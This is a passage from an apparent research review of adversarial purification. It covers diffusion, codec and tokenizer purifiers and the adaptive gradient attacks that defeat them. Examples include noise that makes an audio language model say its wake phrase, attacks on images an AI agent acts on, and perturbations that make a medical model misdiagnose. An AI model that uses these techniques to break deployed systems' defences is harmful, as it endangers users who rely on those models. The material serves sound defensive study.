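Up to a setting of 1.5, clean and robust accuracy both rise. The coarse estimate loses so much detail that the classifier makes mistakes on clean and attacked pictures alike, and restoring the detail helps with both. Beyond 1.5, clean accuracy barely changes but robust accuracy drops sharply. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the drop to exaggerating unstable differences between the two estimates. So the trade-off between removing the perturbation and keeping detail appears only at higher settings. These figures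 come from an attack that approximates the purifier's workings. A more thorough attack, tested on 128 pictures, cut robust accuracy to 71.1%.

The basic version of TARO uses only half of the recovery formula, the prior, and has no alteration model. Only the starting point and the limited number of steps keep the result close to the received picture. A spelling corrector built this way would start from the typed word and move towards more common ones, without checking how likely each was to be mistyped that way.

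Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, had already built a purifier with both halves, called AAOpt. If *y* is the received picture and *x* the current estimate, it minimises

$$-\log p(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pert}}(x - y)$$

The difference *x* − *y* is what the purifier has changed so far, which should be the attacker's perturbation with its sign reversed. A second model, trained on examples of attacks, scores how much this difference resembles a real perturbation, and λ sets the weight of that score. For instance, if the search started to erase the lettering on a stop sign, the difference would contain letter shapes, which perturbations don't normally have, so the score would fall.

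Whether the extra model helps depends on the attack. When attacks could change each value by up to 8/255, adding the model to TARO slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.9%. When the limit was on the overall size of the change instead, adding it raised robust accuracy from 69.2% to 88.2%. However, the defence then needs examples of attacks, and may do worse on a kind it has not seen. TARO can get a similar result without such examples. Penalising disagreement between the coarse and fine estimates raised robust accuracy to 89.0% under the same limit on overall size.

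### Relations between parts of a picture

A masked autoencoder learns about images much as BERT learns language. It divides each image into patches, hides some, and reconstructs them from the rest. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that imperceptible perturbations badly disrupt this reconstruction.

They traced the problem to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. In one photograph, the hidden patch was a hole in a roll of tape. When the picture was clean, the model relied mainly on a similar hole and the surrounding patches, but when it was attacked, the model relied on distant patches that differed in colour and shape.

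Ideally, a purifier would restore these weights to their values in the original picture, but the defender doesn't have the original. AMRM-Pure instead lowers the reconstruction error by adjusting pixel values in small steps within a fixed limit. Dou and colleagues prove that, apart from some constant terms, a large shift in the weights forces a large reconstruction error. A low error therefore suggests that the patches relate to one another normally again, although a picture that has only become smoother may also be easy to reconstruct.

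On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 40.5% with a simple masked autoencoder and 50.6% with a diffusion model trained on masked patches, so the stronger prior again did better. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the researchers also trained the diffusion model to help the classifier choose the right category. That gain came from training for classification rather than from a better model of what pictures look like.

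AMRM-Pure may also preserve more of the detail that separates similar categories. In the AMRM-Pure paper's tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 45.2%, while AMRM-Pure's diffusion-model version reached 70.0% before the extra training.

### Attacking the attack

A defender can also look for a small change to the picture that undoes the attacker's change. This is difficult because the defender doesn't know which label to push the picture towards, whereas the attacker knows the correct label and can push the picture away from it.

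In 2021, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues got around this with a test that needs no labels, described in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. Their defence makes several versions of the received picture by cropping it and changing its colours. A small network converts each version into a list of numbers, and a *contrastive loss* is low when versions of the same picture get similar lists and different pictures get different ones. Attacks on the classifier also raised this loss, even though they did not target it. The defence takes 40 small steps to find a counter-perturbation that lowers the loss, adds it to the picture, and classifies the result. In one example, an attack changed the label of an Italian greyhound to "whippet", and the counter-perturbation changed it back.

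The defence brought moderate gains to classifiers that already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 60.2% to 67.8% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but only from 62.2% to 64.4% against a different attack. Allowing larger counter-perturbations often lowered accuracy on unattacked images, since the defence changes those too.

Mao and colleagues also checked how far the counter-perturbation reversed the attack inside the classifier. They compared the features, the numbers the classifier computes just before choosing a label, for the clean, attacked and repaired versions of each picture. Among pictures that the classifier labelled correctly again after repair, the repaired features were on average only about 10% closer to the clean ones than the attacked features had been, so most of the damage to the features remained.

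*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) combines this idea with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the method moves the image towards more probable images and also in the opposite direction to the one an attack would take. A separate purifier supplies this second direction.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, recover only the label. Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, which leaves the picture just across the boundary between two categories. Their method attacks the picture again, lowering the classifier's confidence in its current answer until the answer changes, and takes the new label as the original one. It needs no training and also works on speech. But it would always mislabel an unattacked picture that the classifier had labelled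 correctly, so it depends on a detector to decide which inputs to process.

### Estimating the perturbation, and what counts as success

These methods are scored almost entirely on the first of the three goals of recovery, a correct decision. DiffPure, NADD, TARO, AAOpt, AMRM-Pure and the reverse attack of Mao and colleagues report clean and robust accuracy, and Morimoto and colleagues count correct labels. AMRM-Pure's full title mentions preserving meaning, but its main results are classification scores. A direct test of meaning might be to have people describe the cleaned picture.

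Yao (2025), in *Reverse Engineer of Deceptions*, also measures distance from the original picture, because he wants to find out what the attacker did. He trains a network on pairs of attacked and original pictures to predict the original, then subtracts its prediction from the attacked picture to estimate the perturbation. To test that estimate, he adds it to the true original and checks whether the classifier makes the same mistake it made under attack.

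He compared three ways of training the network:

| What the network learned to match | Distance from original | Same label as original | Estimate causes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values only | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Pixel values and the original's label | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Pixel values and both labels, original and attacked | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The network whose output was closest to the original pictures was by far the worst at recovering their labels. Because perturbations are small, a restored picture can have pixel values very close to the original's and still contain enough of the perturbation to mislead the classifier. Matching both labels and pixel values roughly doubled the share of correct decisions but increased the pixel error.

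In another experiment, Yao gave an ordinary attack program the true label, the classifier and the attacker's budget, and used it to push attacked pictures back towards the right category. With one setting, it restored the label 99.8% of the time, which would count as nearly perfect recovery by the usual measure of a purifier. But the pictures' average distance from their originals grew from 20.6 to 27.5, and the estimated perturbation reproduced the original mistake in only 4.8% of cases.

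Yao's network, trained to match both labels, reduced the distance to 11.7 in the same comparison and restored 83.2% of the labels. When he tested it on larger photographs against an attacker who also had a copy of the network, it restored only 36.3%.

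## The case that informed attackers defeat restoration

Most of the robust accuracies in the previous section come from the purifiers' designers, and stronger attacks have since lowered several of these figures. Sceptics expect more of them to fall. They argue that a picture's colour values are nearly continuous, which lets an attacker calculate the small changes that do the most harm. A purifier only adds one more calculation between the picture and the classifier's answer, so an attacker who has a copy of the purifier can account for that step and look for changes that survive the cleaning.

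### How an attack gets through a purifier

The attacker's main tool is the *gradient*, a list with one number for every colour value in the picture. Each number gives how quickly the classifier's error grows as that value rises. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla L(f(P(x_i)), y)\big)$$

Here *P* is the purifier, *f* is the classifier, and *L* is the classifier's error when the correct label is *y*. The attack moves every value by a small step *s* in the direction that raises the error, and Π pulls back any value that goes over the budget. A non-adaptive attack uses the same formula without *P*. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) tests purifiers using 100 updates with steps of 2/255. With a budget of 8/255, a value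 can reach its limit in four steps, so most of the updates correct the direction.

An attacker who takes the purifier *P* into account may alter the pixels differently. Suppose *P* replaces two neighbouring pixel values, *a* and *b*, with their average, and the classifier's score for a wrong label is 3*a* − 2*b*. An attacker who ignores *P* raises *a* by 8 levels and lowers *b* by 8. This would add 40 to the score without *P*, but the average stays the same, so *P* cancels the attack. With *P*, the score equals the average of *a* and *b*, so an attacker who accounts for *P* raises both by 8, and the score rises by 8.

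The second attack survives cleaning, but it has only a fifth of the effect that the first would have had on an undefended classifier, and that may not be enough to change the label. So the sceptical argument shows that informed attackers do better than uninformed ones, but it doesn't prove that they always win. A perfect purifier would return the same picture whatever the attacker did within the budget, and the gradient through it would be zero. Experiments are needed to measure how close real purifiers come to this.

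### The number of possible alterations

By the count given earlier, a budget of 8/255 allows about 10<sup>3780</sup> versions of one small picture, but that number alone doesn't prove that some of them will get past any given purifier.

But random noise comes in just as many versions, and purifiers remove it easily. When Wesego and Rooshenas added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, a classifier labelled 45.6% of them correctly without a purifier and 92.0% with the purifier TARO.

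An attacker needs only one version that survives, but has to find it. If one version in 10<sup>1000</sup> survived, there would be 10<sup>2780</sup> of them, and someone guessing at random would still never find one. Gradients make the search practical. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reports that DiffPure kept about 83% robust accuracy against two attack programs that only submit pictures and observe the results, but 46.9% against the paper's own attack, which uses gradients.

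Keeping the purifier secret would therefore help. But DiffPure relies on a pretrained diffusion model, so an attacker who obtains the same model or a similar one may be able to copy the purifier closely enough to design an attack against it.

### Why these purifiers are hard to test

A high robust accuracy can mean that the purifier works or that the attack was faulty, and attacks on diffusion purifiers are easy to get wrong. DiffPure runs hundreds of denoising steps, each through a network with tens of layers, so the gradient must pass back through thousands of layers. Kang and colleagues explain that it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it does. Computing the gradient also takes a lot of memory, and the purifier's random noise changes it on every run.

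Many tests have avoided the long calculation by using *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attack runs the real purifier to get the classifier's output, but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned the picture unchanged. In the two-pixel example, BPDA would raise *a* and lower *b*, and the averaging would cancel these changes.

BPDA works better on real filters than on that example. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave most of a picture's structure intact, so the approximation is fairly accurate. Diffusion purifiers make larger changes, even to clean pictures, and the approximation fails. According to Yuezhang and Wei, BPDA assumes that purification brings an attacked picture close to the clean one, an assumption their own distance measurements contradicted.

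The resulting errors are very large. Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 86.1% robust accuracy under BPDA, but less than half that under exact gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, scored 47.2% under BPDA and 0% under attacks using its actual gradients.

The DiffPure paper used a better approximation, the *adjoint method*, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how precisely the software solves the equation. Lee and Kim calculated ordinary gradients through a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% against attacks using the adjoint method and 46.8% against attacks using the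 shortened version.

Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence whose designers had used the adjoint method. SODEF seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8% when tested with that method. With direct gradients, accuracy with SODEF was 49.3%, lower than without it.

One software setting can also invalidate a test. CLIPure cleans a picture by taking gradient steps, so an attacker needs to know how those steps would change if the picture changed. This requires the gradient of a gradient. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, discards the information needed to compute it unless the programmer asks to keep it. Without that information, the calculation treats each cleaning step as a shift that doesn't depend on the picture, which is equivalent to BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas corrected the setting and retested two versions of CLIPure, which had reported robust accuracies of 91.1%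 and 88.0%. Both fell to 0%.

### Memory and randomness

An ordinary gradient calculation stores the intermediate results of every step until the end. When Du and colleagues tried this on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps, they ran out of memory after 150. They then used *gradient checkpointing*, which stores only the picture and the random noise at each step. The calculation works backwards one step at a time, recomputing each step's intermediate results and then discarding them. This roughly doubles the computing time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

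The 1,500-step purifier uses an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible a picture is. The original model's second derivatives were zero, so an attack using exact gradients would have done no better than BPDA. Du and colleagues therefore retrained the model with smoother internal functions. The retrained version's robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients.

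Attackers also have to deal with randomness, because a change that defeats one run of DiffPure may fail on the next, when the noise is different. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs, often 20, to find a change that works against most of them. With 100 updates, 20 runs per update and 100 denoising steps per run, an attack on one small picture takes 200,000 denoising steps, plus the backward calculations.

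One such experiment on DiffPure, with 510 pictures, took Du and colleagues nine days. Such long running times leave some defences untested. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* left one audio purifier out of its adaptive test because every run needed three passes through a diffusion model.

Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. If DiffPure cleans a picture properly nine times out of ten, a test that makes 100 attempts and stops at the first failure will almost certainly count the attack as successful. Du and colleagues instead save the attacked pictures and classify each one from the average of 50 fresh cleanings. When they rechecked the attack of Kang and colleagues this way, DiffPure kept 61.6% accuracy, compared with 46.9% in the original paper.

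The better way to score a defence depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who can upload a picture repeatedly needs the defence to fail only once, while one who gets a single attempt needs a change that works most of the time.

A careful test also checks whether the attack is strong enough. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) does this for diffusion purifiers that clean images of web-shop pages before an AI agent acts on them. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15, so the shorter attack had probably made the second purifier look more robust than it was.

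The researchers also raised the budget to as much as 128/255, which is enough to turn a whole page grey. Accuracy fell to 30% for one purifier and 35% for the other. If it had stayed high, that would have meant the attack was faulty. These checks covered only 10 to 20 pages.

### DiffPure's falling score

DiffPure has faced more of these tests than most purifiers. Kang and colleagues dealt with the vanishing gradient by adding a second goal to the attack. At several points during denoising, the attack pushes the picture away from the version that had the same amount of noise while noise was being added. This gives the attack a signal that doesn't have to pass through the whole chain of steps. Du and colleagues and *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a rival purifier, later attacked DiffPure with exact gradients.

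| Test | Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) | AutoAttack with the adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Kang and colleagues (2023) | Added goal at intermediate steps | 46.9% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | PGD through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | PGD with exact gradients | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues (2026) | AutoAttack's version of PGD with exact gradients | 42.8% |
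| Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) | DiffBreak, using smooth changes | 0% |

All the tests except the last used a budget of 8/255, but they differ in other ways. *ADBM* compares its result with 71.3%, DiffPure's original score with a larger classifier. Du and colleagues averaged 50 cleanings per picture, and got 45.7% with a single cleaning. Most of these tests used about 500 pictures. Still, several groups using different methods got between 42% and 47%, so the original 70.6% was far too high.

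The 0% comes from DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu introduced in 2025. Wesego and Rooshenas ran it on 64 pictures and a version of DiffPure with a different diffusion model, so the figure doesn't continue the same series. More importantly, DiffBreak uses measures of perceptual similarity such as LPIPS instead of limiting the change to 8/255 per value. LPIPS compares two pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them, so a change can be large in brightness levels and still score as a small difference. The result therefore doesn't establish how DiffPure would do under the usual 8/255 limit.

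DiffBreak's changes are also *low-frequency*, meaning they vary smoothly across the picture. Noise hides such changes poorly, for the same reason it leaves large features intact. In the earlier high-noise example, the attacker's change to a single value shrank to 0.042, while the noise had a typical size of 0.707. If the attacker shifts a block of 400 pixels by the same amount, the block's average still moves by 0.042, but the noise in that average is only about 0.035. The shift is now larger than the noise, so the denoiser may well treat it as part of the picture.

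The 8/255 limit is a convention that makes tests comparable, and real attackers don't have to respect it. They only need people not to notice the change. A limit based on a perceptual measure such as LPIPS is arguably closer to that requirement, although LPIPS only estimates what people notice.

### What protection remains

At 8/255, an ordinary classifier with no purifier scores 0%, so DiffPure's 42.8% is still an improvement. Smaller changes do less damage. Accuracy was 71.9% when Kang and colleagues halved their attack's budget, and Du and colleagues measured 77.7% when the limit was on the overall size of the change. Larger photographs are harder to protect. On 100 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 4/255, an attack using exact gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy to 22%, compared with the 40.9% the original paper reported for the same type of classifier.

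Much of the remaining protection seems to come from unpredictability. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the purifier's random choices and concludes that diffusion-based purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove a perturbation. The sharp drop that Yuezhang and Wei measured under the same condition is consistent with this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purified pictures respond to small changes and finds that cleaning more often weakens or redirects a perturbation than removes it.

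Random noise is still useful because a real attacker usually can't know it in advance. But it protects the classifier's decision without recovering the picture, and an attacker can partly overcome it by averaging.

The corrected scores also change the comparison with adversarial training. The DiffPure paper reported that its method beat the best adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.4 percentage points. In a more recent comparison by Dou and colleagues, adversarially trained classifiers scored between 60.7% and 63.4% under AutoAttack, about 20 points above DiffPure's corrected score.

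Newer purifiers have closed most of that gap. Dou and colleagues tested several on 512 pictures, using exact gradients and averaging. *ADBM*'s purifier, which also uses a diffusion model, scored 47.7%. DiffPure reached 55.8% with a diffusion model that *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* trained on perturbed pictures. AMRM-Pure's best version reached 62.1%, about level with adversarial training. Both of the higher scores depended on further training aimed at attacks or at the classifier's decision.

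### The reply: model the attacker too

Wesego and Rooshenas offer the strongest evidence against the sceptics. The basic version of TARO dropped to 71.1% under full gradients, but they also tested a version with AAOpt's model of the attacker's perturbations. That version kept 87.5% on 128 pictures under AutoAttack, which used gradients through the whole purifier and averaged over its randomness. Under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which reduced DiffPure to zero, it kept 90.1% on 64 pictures, averaged over three trials.

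The samples are small, but the margins of error, roughly 6 points for the first result and 7 for the second, are far too small to explain the gap between TARO and DiffPure. A more serious concern is that the attacks may have been too weak.

AutoAttack is a poor choice against random purifiers. Lee and Kim found that it left DiffPure at 63.6%, while PGD with averaging left it at 46.8%. Dou and colleagues' best purifier scored 75.8% under AutoAttack and 62.1% under PGD. Wesego and Rooshenas ran PGD with averaging on TARO, but they used an approximate gradient and report no test of PGD with full gradients. If that test lowered TARO's score by as much as the switch from AutoAttack to PGD lowered the other two purifiers' scores, TARO would fall from 87.5% to between 70% and 74%. This is only a guess from two other defences, and the result would still be higher than any purifier's score under PGD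 in Dou and colleagues' comparison.

Wesego and Rooshenas were at least aware of the problem, since they had corrected CLIPure's score. TARO's code contains a shortcut that blocks part of the gradient, so they removed it and repeated the PGD test. Robust accuracy with the attacker model fell only from 86.9% to 85.9%. They also tried pictures that DiffBreak had designed to defeat DiffPure, and TARO classified 94.7% of them correctly.

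No independent test of TARO appears to have been published since the paper came out in May 2026. This is weak evidence in its favour so far, because DiffPure's original score also stood for most of a year before other researchers lowered it.

### Is text safer, or only less tested?

Text purifiers have no comparable record of attacks. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 50 papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences, with a search that ended in May 2026. They found three diffusion-style purifiers for text classifiers and one defence for models that accept both images and text, but no published attack that calculates gradients through any of the four, the way Kang and colleagues did for DiffPure.

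The mask-and-refill defence by Li, Song and Qiu, one of the three text purifiers, scored well against an attack that wasn't tailored to it. DiffPure also looked strong before 2023, against attacks that couldn't use its gradients properly. The survey doesn't cover spell-checkers or correctors for look-alike letters, so it doesn't show how well those would do against an informed attacker.

Text may be harder to attack than images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make the word "good" slightly more like "fine". A language model represents words as lists of numbers, and an attacker can use a gradient to find harmful changes to those numbers. But a small change usually produces a list that doesn't match any word. The attacker then has to round to a real word, which may undo the attack.

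Attackers can partly get around this. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe *continuous relaxations*, which let an attack blend words while it searches. It might start with 70% "good" and 30% "fine", adjust the proportions using gradients, and settle on one word at the end.

Some text purifiers also work on continuous values. DiffuseDef, for example, adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text and then removes the noise, much as DiffPure does with pixels. In principle, an attacker could calculate gradients through that step as they would for an image, and only the choice of words would remain discrete.

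An attacker may not need gradients when there are few possibilities. Suppose each of the seven letters in "bitcoin" has ten usable look-alikes. With the ordinary letters included, there are 11<sup>7</sup>, or about 19 million, spellings. A spammer who tested 1,000 a second on a copy of the corrector could try them all in under six hours and keep any it failed to correct. Nobody can search 10<sup>3780</sup> pictures this way. The study of computer science problems described earlier used a similar search on a small scale.

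But a defender can use the same short list. Someone who finds that a corrector misses a variant of the letter "i" can add it and permanently fix that gap. The attacker can't invent endless replacements, because people still have to read the message. Repairing an image purifier is harder, since blocking one perturbation leaves an enormous number of others that people can't see.

Synonym swaps don't give the defender this advantage, because every replacement is an ordinary word and there are too many combinations to list. The mask-and-refill defence did much worse when the attack had more substitutes to choose from, even though that attack took no account of how the defence works. Text is probably safer from informed attackers who disguise letters, but its defences against word replacement have mostly not been tested against the kind of attack that defeated DiffPure.

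## The case for converting media into codes or text first

Altered text is easier to recover than altered images or audio, partly because text consists of discrete units. Some researchers therefore convert media into discrete units before giving it to a model, hoping the conversion will round away small perturbations.

A neural codec turns a recording or picture into codes and usually back again, so the model still receives a signal. Transcription and captioning give the model only words.

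### How a neural codec rounds a signal

A neural codec has an encoder, one or more *codebooks* and a decoder. The encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers. A codebook is a fixed set of such lists, called *codewords*, which the codec learned from ordinary recordings. The codec replaces each list from the encoder with the nearest codeword.

A single codebook gives only a rough match, so many codecs use *residual vector quantisation*, in which each further codebook encodes the error left by the one before. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, write this as

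$$q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

Here *r*₁ is the encoder's output, and *Q*ₖ picks the nearest codeword in codebook *k*. The remaining error, or residual, goes to the next codebook. The codec adds up the chosen codewords, and the decoder turns the sum back into sound.

Suppose the encoder's output is a single number, the first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8, and the second contains −1, 0 and 1.

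| | Encoder's output | First codeword | Residual | Second codeword | Sum sent to decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 5.7 | 4 | 1.7 | 1 | 5 |
| Smaller perturbation | 5.9 | 4 | 1.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Larger perturbation | 6.1 | 8 | −1.9 | −1 | 7 |

Rounding removes the smaller perturbation, so the decoder receives the same sum as before. The larger one moves the encoder's output by only 0.4, but this takes it past 6, the midpoint between 4 and 8, so the sum changes by 2. Rounding can therefore magnify a perturbation as well as remove it, and an attacker who knows the codebooks can design perturbations that cross the rounding boundaries.

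The number of codebooks, or depth, determines how finely the codec rounds the encoder's output. A codec with few codebooks discards much of the perturbation but also much of the speech, and adding codebooks preserves more of both.

### Speech recognition behind a codec

Researchers usually score speech recognisers by *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "send it to my wallet" and the transcript reads "send it to my old wall", one word is wrong and one is added, so the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Added words can push the rate above 100%.

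Prescott and colleagues placed three pretrained neural codecs in front of small versions of two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They used 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud in English. Each sample of the waveform lies between −1 and 1, and the attacks could change it by at most a fixed budget, from 0.0001 to 0.02. These are the word error rates under a non-adaptive attack with a budget of 0.001:

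| Condition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, then DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, then Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Random noise of the same size left Whisper's error rate at 5.2%, so the damage came from the design of the perturbation. The neural codecs removed most of that damage. MP3 and Opus, two conventional compression formats, helped Whisper less and made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did under the attack alone. Opus used about as many bits per second as the neural codecs and MP3 used more, so stronger compression doesn't explain the neural codecs' advantage.

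The neural codecs often did best with an intermediate number of codebooks. With too few, the recogniser lost parts of the speech, and with too many, more of the perturbation survived.

Rounding gives an attacker who knows about the codec no useful gradient. Moving the encoder's output from 5.7 to 5.8 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Prescott and colleagues first tried BPDA with averaging, which calculates the gradient as if the codec had returned the recording unchanged. With a budget of 0.005, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% when the audio passed through any of the neural codecs, compared with 59% when it passed through MP3.

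The informed attack's 7% error rate should have raised suspicions, because the non-adaptive attack had caused 9% to 11% with a fifth of the budget. The informed attack was probably failing to find harmful changes. The researchers confirmed that it made little progress towards its goal, even at larger budgets.

They then used an attack called SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces the choice of one codeword with a weighted blend of all of them. If *r* is the number to be rounded and *e*ⱼ is a codeword, its weight is

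$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r - e_\ell\|^2/\tau)}$$

In the example above, take an encoder output of 5.9 and set τ to 1. The codeword 4 gets a weight of 0.69 and 8 gets 0.31, so the blend is 5.24. Raising the output to 6.0 raises the blend to 6, so the gradient now points the attacker towards the boundary. The attack gradually lowers τ to about 0.1, where almost all the weight falls on the nearest codeword and the blend is close to real rounding. Attacks on text classifiers blend words in the same way. The final test still uses the real codec.

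With a budget of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the highest error rates of the three attacks. Its lead was much larger at shallow and intermediate depths, which largely removed the apparent best depth. In most combinations of codec and recogniser, the error rate levelled off or fell as the number of codebooks grew, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. An engineer who chose a depth using the non-adaptive test could therefore have picked one that works poorly against an informed attacker. Stronger attacks than SoftVQ-PGD may be possible, because the researchers used the same schedule for τ in every test instead of tuning it to each codec.

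These attacks only tried to make the transcript wrong. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, designed noise that made the audio language model Qwen2-Audio output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". Without a defence, the attack worked every time. Passing the audio through the EnCodec codec cut the success rate to 0% at four bitrates and to 50% at the highest, where the codec preserves the most detail.

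The noise was not designed to survive the codec, and Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker could adapt it to do so. In their tests of a simpler obstacle, shifting the noise in time made it fail unless it had been designed with random shifts.

### Compression that produces realistic pictures

Compression can also serve as a purifier for images. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that such purifiers were harder to attack when their output was more realistic. Reconstructions are realistic if, taken together, they resemble natural photographs, even if each differs from its original. For example, if compression discards the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic decoder invents plausible leaves that weren't in the photograph.

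One of the compression models they tested, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism. They attacked it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using 400 updates and computing gradients through the whole purifier.

| Budget | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| 4/255 | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

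Some of the improvement comes from better clean accuracy, since the classifier is more accurate on realistic pictures even without an attack. But under the 4/255 attack, the high-realism setting kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting kept only 17%, so realism also helped against the attack.

Räber and colleagues attribute this to real robustness rather than *gradient masking*, where a defence looks strong only because it spoils the attacker's gradients. Another compression model, Hyperprior, was a clear case of masking. At 4/255, it kept 79% accuracy under an attack that used its own gradients, and replacing those gradients with random numbers made almost no difference. When the attack used gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 1%.

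CRDR's own gradients, by contrast, gave the most effective attack, or close to it, and accuracy fell almost to zero as the attack budget grew. The researchers also measured how erratically the classifier's error changed around attacked pictures. The two realism settings gave similar results, so greater realism didn't seem to make the gradients less useful.

This is good evidence that realism isn't just masking, but the protection is modest. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism fell from 36.1% after 10 updates to 19.2% after 400, when it had nearly levelled off. The purifier also lowered the accuracy of all 11 already robust classifiers it was tested with. Its main practical advantage is speed. CRDR cleans 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds, whereas a diffusion purifier that Lee and Kim proposed takes over an hour.

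The realism comes from the decoder's prior over what photographs look like. Räber and colleagues' finding therefore supports restoration with a good prior at least as much as it supports rounding to discrete codes.

A later attempt to use realism failed against informed attackers. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, trained decoders to produce realistic medical images even from attacked codes. With MedITok, a converter trained on clinical images, this training raised a diagnostic classifier's AUC under a non-adaptive attack from 0.70 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. An adaptive attack reduced AUC to about zero on all three converters with learned codebooks, so the classifier ranked nearly every pair of healthy and diseased images in the wrong order. The researchers trained each decoder on only 128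 images, so a decoder with more training might do better.

### Models that read the codes directly

Some models skip the decoder and process the codes directly, much as a language model processes words. The component that produces the codes is called a *tokenizer*. If discrete codes were enough to protect a model, these models should be hard to attack.

Discrete image tokenizers are very easy to attack. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built on a tokenizer called UniTok. Its accuracy averaged 84.1% over three sets of clean photographs and 0% under attack. The attack budget was 2/255, a quarter of the limit in most of the image tests described earlier.

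The researchers could also control a model's captions by attacking the tokenizer alone. They perturbed a photograph of fruit so that its representation resembled a dog's, and the model described "a serene moment with a Samoyed".

The comparison with text fails because of the step before rounding. A text tokenizer splits up characters that people can see, so an attacker must change the visible text to change the tokens. An image or speech tokenizer first passes the signal through a deep network, and an attacker can use that network's gradients to change the codes while the picture or recording seems the same to people.

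Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, found that one perturbation changed 99.9% of a speech tokenizer's codes, while random noise of equal energy changed 56%. They designed the perturbation using that tokenizer and several other speech encoders, but it also disrupted speech recognisers and audio language models that they had not used.

However, changing the codes is not always harmful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attacks altered about 125 of the 128 codes for a picture even when they failed to change a model's answer. Loughzali and colleagues investigated this with LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its tokenizer. One version of their attack stopped pushing once a code had changed, while the other kept pushing.

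Both versions changed nearly all the codes, but the second moved the tokenizer's internal representation about twice as far. LLaVA-Med still gave 98% of its correct answers under the first version, but only 1% under the second. The second version made it report advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina. The test used only 20 images from each of three datasets, but the difference is very large.

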